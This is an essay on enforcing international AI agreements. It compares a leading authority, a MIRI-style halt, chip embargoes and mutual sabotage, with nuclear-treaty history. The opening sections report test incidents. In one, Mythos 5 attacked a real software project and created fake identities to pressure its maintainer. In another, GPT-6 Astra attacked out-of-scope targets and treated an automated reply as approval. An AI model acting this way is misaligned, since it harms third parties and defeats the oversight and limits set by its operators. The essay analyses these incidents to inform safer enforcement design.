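The attack ended on 13 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If an enforcing body's agents did this to a country, that country's government might spend the week believing the attack was deliberate.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an accident the same month. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by testing seven models on them in 122 runs. It had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, but had not explicitly told them what they could and could not use it for, as OpenAI explains in its own account. After Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed to get the protected information it was looking for in the simulation, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake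 identities to pressure the project's maintainer, but the attack failed.

AISI and Anthropic investigated whether vague instructions explained that behaviour. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point, and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Mythos 5's attack rate did not fall when AISI told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out, or wrongly conclude that the target was simulated.

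People made the first mistake in four other incidents involving Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic says the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An authority could make a similar mistake by giving its AI the wrong address for a data centre.

AISI also studied this behaviour in full simulation, where no real system was at risk. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI gave it and two older OpenAI models a security test with limits on what they could attack. Help Net Security reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside those limits in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then specified in rewritten instructions that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the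 internet.

AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result, which is a good reason not to treat 29.2% as a prediction of its behavior elsewhere. This is only partly reassuring, because Mythos 5 also treated its target as simulated when the target was real. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. Those safeguards would be on for ordinary users, but an enforcement AI might need to work without them because its job would be to attack computers.

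OpenAI designed a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether models would stay within their limits when a task was difficult or impossible. Without safeguards, Sol exceeded its limits in 48% of cases and Astra never did. An authority that relied on this test alone would have thought Astra the safer choice, but AISI's simulation ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

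These incidents suggest that clear instructions may not be enough to keep a capable hacking agent within its limits. However, none of the models was trained to enforce a treaty, and one built for that purpose might behave better. The incidents are also weak evidence about whether superintelligence would try to take power.

The authority could use an older, better-understood model for enforcement and keep its newest one in the laboratory, but the older one might not be good enough. AISI tested models on a fictional company's hardened network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so a real government's data centre could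 be much harder to break into. Still, the model that could break into the network was also the one that attacked forbidden targets more often in AISI's simulation.

### Mistaken enforcement

An AI that stays within its instructions can still lead the authority to accuse an innocent country. Suppose the authority monitors 1,000 data centres, and two of them are breaking the rules. Its AI correctly flags 95% of the sites in breach and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, it will produce 1.9 true alarms (95% of 2) and about 10 false ones (1% of 998). Despite the low error rates, only about 16% of the alarms will be real, because innocent sites far outnumber guilty ones.

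A better AI could reduce the errors, but a lower compute limit might bring them back by adding many more small sites to monitor.

| Monitoring (two sites in breach) | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sites, 1% wrongly flagged | 1.9 | 10 | 16% |
| 1,000 sites, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 1.9 | 1 | 66% |
| 10,000 sites, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 1.9 | 10 | 16% |

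Whether to act on an alarm also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If an alarm has a 16% chance of being real, attacking at once appears worthwhile when missing a breach would be more than about five times as bad as attacking an innocent site. An authority that believes a breach could end in human extinction will easily consider missing one that much worse. It could therefore attack on the first alarm every time, knowing that it would be wrong about five times in six.

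This calculation changes if the innocent country has nuclear weapons, because a mistaken attack could then be catastrophic too. Katzke and Futerman think a nuclear power that feared losing its deterrent might strike first with cyber attacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. A government that found the authority's AI inside one of its data centres couldn't easily tell whether the AI was looking for a training run or for a way into its missile controls. The authority might not know either, if the AI had exceeded its instructions.

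Suppose the authority wrongly attacks sites in nuclear-armed countries three times a year, and each attack has a 1% chance of starting a war. Over ten years, the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. These numbers are also invented, but an error rate that seems tolerable for a single operation may be unacceptable for a permanent enforcement system, because the risk accumulates with each wrongful attack.

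The speed of AI cyberattacks makes such errors harder to correct. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into AISI's hardened network, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If the target also used AI to defend itself and retaliate, the two systems could do a lot of damage before either government understood what had started the exchange.

### Ways to make enforcement safer

The authority could require a person to approve every attack. There would usually be time, since a large training run takes weeks or months and governments can pass on urgent warnings quickly. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the American CRITIC system, which carries critical intelligence to the president, cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year.

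But approval has to be more than a message to the AI. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A safer system would physically or cryptographically block the AI from reaching a target until an official approved that particular target, and would withdraw access when the operation ended. It could still fail if the official had inaccurate information or the AI found a way around the block.

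A second check would make alarms more reliable, provided it fails for different reasons than the first. If the authority retested every flagged site with an equally accurate but fully independent method, it would expect about 1.8 true alarms and 0.1 false ones, so an alarm confirmed by both tests would be 95% likely to be real. But if half of the first test's false alarms came from an unusual but legal kind of data centre that both methods wrongly flagged, only about 26% of the confirmed alarms would be real. A human inspection of the building would therefore be a much better second check than another copy of the same model.

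The authority could also begin with reversible measures. After the first alarm, it could ask for an explanation, then send inspectors, and then require the site to stop computing for a few days. If the alarm was false, the country would lose some computing time. A guilty country could use the delay to copy its model or move its work elsewhere, so the authority would have to set a deadline for each step. Another precaution is to keep large training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman propose this to protect secrets during inspections, but it would also make an attack on a training cluster look less like an attack on a country's defences.

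None of these steps would make the authority's own AI development safe. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a US government project, and several would suit a joint one. Any technician could halt a training run immediately, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior staff. The person who carried out the halt would have no contact with the model, so that it couldn't manipulate them. Before each new stage of development, the technical team would have to persuade a supermajority of an expert board with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The board would also decide whether to give a model access to more systems, which could include the tools it needed for enforcement.

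An emergency stop would be riskier in a joint authority, because some of its staff might be loyal to a government that was breaking the agreement. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises the danger of sabotage and suggests requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour. An hour's pause would rarely matter if the violator still had weeks of training left, but it could ruin a cyber attack in progress.

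The safety case is a harder problem. American regulators require nuclear reactor designers to show that they expect less than one large core meltdown in 10,000 years. A 2% annual chance of losing control of AI would be 200 times that limit. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. An authority that followed her rules strictly would therefore have to stop at some point and wait for better science.

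She would also limit how much the project could use AI to speed up its own research, since working 30 times faster might require 30 times as many hours of human review. If progress is gradual, an authority could probably accept that limit and keep its lead. In an intelligence explosion, a violator that ignored the limit could overtake the authority within months.

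## Can an agreement be enforced without a leading authority?

A body that enforces an agreement by staying ahead has to keep building the kind of AI the agreement restrains. Other proposals avoid this by leaving enforcement to states. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts dangerous development everywhere, including at home. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies supply advanced chips only to countries that follow safety rules. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival powers can restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

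| Proposal | Who detects a breach | Who decides what to do | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (Scher and colleagues) | Inspectors, national intelligence services, whistleblowers | The United States and China together, or any member alone in the last resort | Member states |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | The organisation's experts, other members, intelligence services of powerful members | Not specified, but presumably the members | Governments that control the chip supply |
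| MAIM (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Each rival's spies | Each rival for itself | The same rival |

### A halt that states enforce themselves

MIRI's draft agreement would give each member 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, bring it into a declared facility and register it. Members would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP, so smaller clusters pose little danger at present. A much lower threshold would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

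The draft also bans some research, because a single discovery can undermine a limit on chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. To police the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. This might work for the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the top AI companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much less likely to catch a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers.

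In the weather-station case, any member could demand an explanation, and the government would have five days to provide it. If the United States and China then agreed on a challenge inspection, inspectors would enter the building within 24 hours. That is fast enough to catch a training run with two months left. But either country could protect its own data centres or an ally's by refusing. To compensate, the draft would let both countries run their own intelligence operations and give them everything the coalition's technical body learns.

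The coalition could respond to a violation by monitoring the violator more closely, making it give up hardware or calling for sanctions. Non-members normally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If milder measures failed, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. It would not need prior permission, so a superpower that blocked an inspection could still face an attack. The American and Chinese council would review the action afterwards, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and would remain open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

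Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their plan. The world would lose some beneficial AI, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments might use the new monitoring powers to oppress people. The United States would also give up its lead in AI, which other plans would use for enforcement. MIRI estimates that this lead was about six months in 2025, so the United States would be giving up less than it might seem. An American government that expected the lead to grow would probably disagree. Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign, and they suggest starting with smaller steps such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs.

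An authority with the best AI could add its own means of stopping a violator, so enforcement wouldn't depend on a member being willing to bomb a data centre. It might also recognise a new training method that ordinary inspectors had never seen. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would learn about new methods mainly by watching medium-sized training runs and testing the models they produced. To learn more, it would have to do the research everyone else had agreed to stop. Scher and colleagues don't trust an international body to do this safely, because they think nobody yet knows how to control such AI. They mention a globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for ending the halt.

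### The nuclear record

Much of the MIRI draft follows nuclear treaties, which have left enforcement to states for more than fifty years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, most of which promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities with inspectors and about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If it suspects hidden work, it can request a special inspection but cannot force its way in, and its board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

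With help from other countries' intelligence, IAEA inspectors identified undeclared plutonium production in North Korea, and in 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions, which did not end the programme. Other countries had thirteen years to act between the request and the test, far longer than an AI authority could expect, but none was willing to fight a country whose artillery could reach Seoul.

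Iran faced almost every kind of enforcement. The Security Council imposed sanctions several times. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. This may be the closest real case of states using a technological lead to enforce limits on a dangerous technology. Stuxnet killed no one and did not start a war, but Iran still had a large programme to bargain over when it agreed to a nuclear deal in 2015. The United States later abandoned the deal, and the dispute continued. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. By February 2026 Iran was telling the IAEA that normal inspections had become impossible, and by 1 March it was under attack again.

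Iraq shows the opposite danger, that enforcers may attack a state that has already stopped. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council sent a special commission to oversee the elimination of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq to reduce its ability to make such weapons although, by Coe and Vaynman's account, it had already suspended its programmes. They had treated Iraq's refusal to cooperate as evidence of a weapons programme, which is easy to do when inspectors can't see what a state is doing.

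Researchers generally credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been. The only countries that now have nuclear weapons outside the treaty are North Korea and three that never joined: India, Pakistan and Israel. That is a respectable record, because the world can survive a few more countries having nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think it could not survive even one badly controlled superintelligence, so on their view the same record would be a failure for an AI agreement. If the danger is smaller or develops more slowly than they believe, enforcement by inspectors and sanctions looks much better.

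A leading authority would have added little to the detection of North Korea's nuclear program. It might have had a better way to respond, between sanctions and war, as Stuxnet was in Iran. But Stuxnet only delayed Iran's program, and governments used the delay to negotiate an agreement that one of them later withdrew from.

### When the UN Charter allows force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The two main exceptions are self-defence, which Article 51 preserves as a right "if an armed attack occurs", and force that the Security Council authorises after it finds a threat to peace.

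The MIRI draft invokes Article 51, the UN Charter's self-defence provision, even though training an AI model is not an armed attack. It argues that the scale and speed of the threat may require states to defend themselves before it arrives. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but the legal case for striking a danger that may never materialise is much weaker. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

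States that join an agreement can consent to some enforcement in advance. Under the MIRI draft, members would agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. This might not help much, because a government could withdraw its consent when an attack was launched, the UN Charter overrides any other treaty that conflicts with it, and non-members would not have consented.

An authority acting without the Council would have no more right to use force than the states that created it, because they can't give it a right they don't have. Better AI would not change that. The authority would have more freedom to use milder measures, such as withholding its models or asking members to stop selling chips, although trade agreements might restrict these. Most lawyers would count a cyberattack as force if it blew up a power station, but they disagree about one that only spoils a training run.

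Going to the UN Security Council would not help against the strongest violators, because the United States and China lead in AI and can each veto any resolution. Bernard Baruch fought over the same problem in 1946. States sometimes use force without the Council's approval, as Israel and the United States did against Iran in 2025, so the UN Charter might not stop an authority either. But a superpower can ignore its critics more easily than a joint body that depends on its members for money, chips and staff. If the authority claimed a right to destroy dangerous AI before anyone used it, others could also use that argument to justify attacking the authority's own data centres, which would hold the most dangerous AI.

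### Control of the chip supply

In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked at OpenAI, proposes an agreement whose members would regulate the most capable AI systems at home, share AI's benefits with poorer countries, and keep non-members from acquiring high-risk systems. The name comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech offering to share the benefits of nuclear energy. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join.

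There would be an international organisation, but it would not own any AI. O'Keefe thinks states are too protective of their AI industries to accept direct regulation from outside, so the organisation would set standards and each government would put them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members, members would assess each other, and powerful countries would use their intelligence services and diplomacy to find and correct lapses. A country that kept failing to meet the standards could be expelled and so lose access to the best chips and AI models.

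This arrangement relies more on the benefits of membership than on force. A small country would have little reason to cheat if membership gave it cheap access to excellent AI, and enforcement would not require military strikes. But O'Keefe warns that a country could join, collect chips and model weights as its share of the benefits, and then leave with them. He also expects the arrangement to work best when private companies do most of the AI development, since governments may be reluctant to restrain their own military projects or national champions.

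Expulsion would not immediately affect the chips a country already had. Suppose they last five years and a fifth of them wear out each year. Suppose also that better methods triple each remaining chip's usefulness for training every year, the lower of the rates used earlier.

| Years after the cut-off | Chips still working | Training capacity compared with the day of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.4 times |
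| 2 | 60% | 5.4 times |
| 3 | 40% | 10.8 times |
| 4 | 20% | 16.2 times |
| 5 | 0% | None |

The country would fall behind the members, who would have new chips in addition to the same methods. But for four years it could train better models than it could on the day of its expulsion. The real figures might be lower, because the country might not learn about every new method and its old chips might not suit them all. Even so, a chip embargo is better at preserving a lead than at keeping any country's AI below a fixed level of danger.

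Domestic chip production would weaken an embargo further. If the expelled country could make enough chips to replace the fifth of its stock that it lost each year, the stock would never shrink. China is the country most likely to manage this. O'Keefe noted in 2024 that it was trying to build an independent chip industry, and Scher and colleagues found a year later that it was already producing some notable AI chips. Each new embargo also gives the embargoed government another reason to fund its own chip factories.

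A leading authority could make expulsion more painful by also withdrawing its own AI, and it might be able to stop a training run on chips that the expelled country already had. But both powers would worry the countries that O'Keefe hopes to attract. Under his plan, those countries must trust that suppliers will keep selling, which is a milder version of the commitment problem that a leading authority would create.

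### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the fear that whoever gets superintelligence first will either dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Other powers can't tolerate either outcome, so they will try to disable any project that seems close to superintelligence. They could begin by spying on the developers, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually fire missiles at it or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

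This requires neither a treaty nor a technological lead, only the ability to damage a rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already fairly easy, because large data centres are above ground and no existing defence can protect them from hypersonic missiles. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building it normally, and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They therefore think MAIM describes the situation the great powers are already in.

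Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to make the standoff less dangerous. Governments could tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly limited their missile defences in 1972 so that neither would feel safe enough to strike first. Inspections would let governments spare data centres that only run ordinary AI services. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to be temporary, while states work out something better.

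Detection is one of the main difficulties. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, points out that monitoring chips and data centres reveals little about new algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors. Spies could miss a similar advance, or mistake a large order of chips for a race to superintelligence when the buyer only wanted to offer cloud computing. They would have to watch many laboratories at once, and the target would struggle to tell whether they were monitoring its progress or stealing its methods.

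In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. That is a fair point, but a government that has publicly promised to attack at a certain point has to decide whether its rival has reached that point, so it relies more on uncertain intelligence.

It is also unclear where that point would be. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research, in which huge numbers of AI systems design their successors with little human help. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, objects that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months or years. They add that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold, since American generals have suggested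 that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no country has tested that threat. The comparison is not very close, because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas a laboratory could hand its research over to AI gradually and in private.

Another objection is that sabotage is a weak penalty (in the terms used earlier, S is small). A government that obeys the threat gives up its project. If it ignores the threat and its rivals sabotage the project, it ends up in much the same place, so it may as well try. If a successful project is worth 1,000 to a government and a failed one costs it only the 20 it spent, sabotage has to succeed about 98% of the time to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja make the more modest but more believable claim that the threat would be useful even if it didn't stop the project,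 because the government would have to spend money on protection and might choose a less risky way to develop AI.

The threat may not be believable. In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He expects such threats would make both sides nervous enough to start a war by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably answer that a few hackers could carry out much of the sabotage. But a cyberattack that looks like an ordinary fault would only delay the project, and the project's owners would learn nothing about what their rival would do next.

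MAIM could still be less dangerous than having no rules. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds that the risk of escalation rises under both mutual sabotage and an unrestrained race. It also warns that MAIM works only if the important governments already believe in it. One leader who did not understand the threat or take it seriously could set off the crisis MAIM was supposed to prevent.

A leading authority could improve on MAIM by having its members decide together whether to attack a project. Its inspectors might determine whether the project was dangerous before a frightened rival acted alone, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves think joint off-switches could make MAIM more stable. But the authority would also be an obvious target. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the idea of an American project to build superintelligence first because China would not wait for it to succeed, and China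 would have the same reason to attack an authority that excluded it. That reason would be much weaker if China belonged to the authority and could see what it was doing.

### Protecting data centres

Mazarr doubts that governments need to threaten each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and in some fields well before others, so no country would suddenly be able to disarm the rest. The United States and China could promise not to attack each other's AI and concentrate on protecting their societies from terrorists, accidents and hackers. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the Cold War and want to discourage conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

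This is attractive if progress is gradual, and it would leave a leading authority with much less to do. But it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous model, and it conflicts with the other ways of enforcing an agreement. Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and harden parts of the AI infrastructure so that a first strike cannot destroy it. Scher and colleagues want to gather chips into declared sites where inspectors can watch them, and Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable. A leading authority would also prefer sites that it could find and disable. If governments spend the next few years protecting their data centres from attack, a later agreement will be harder for anyone to enforce.
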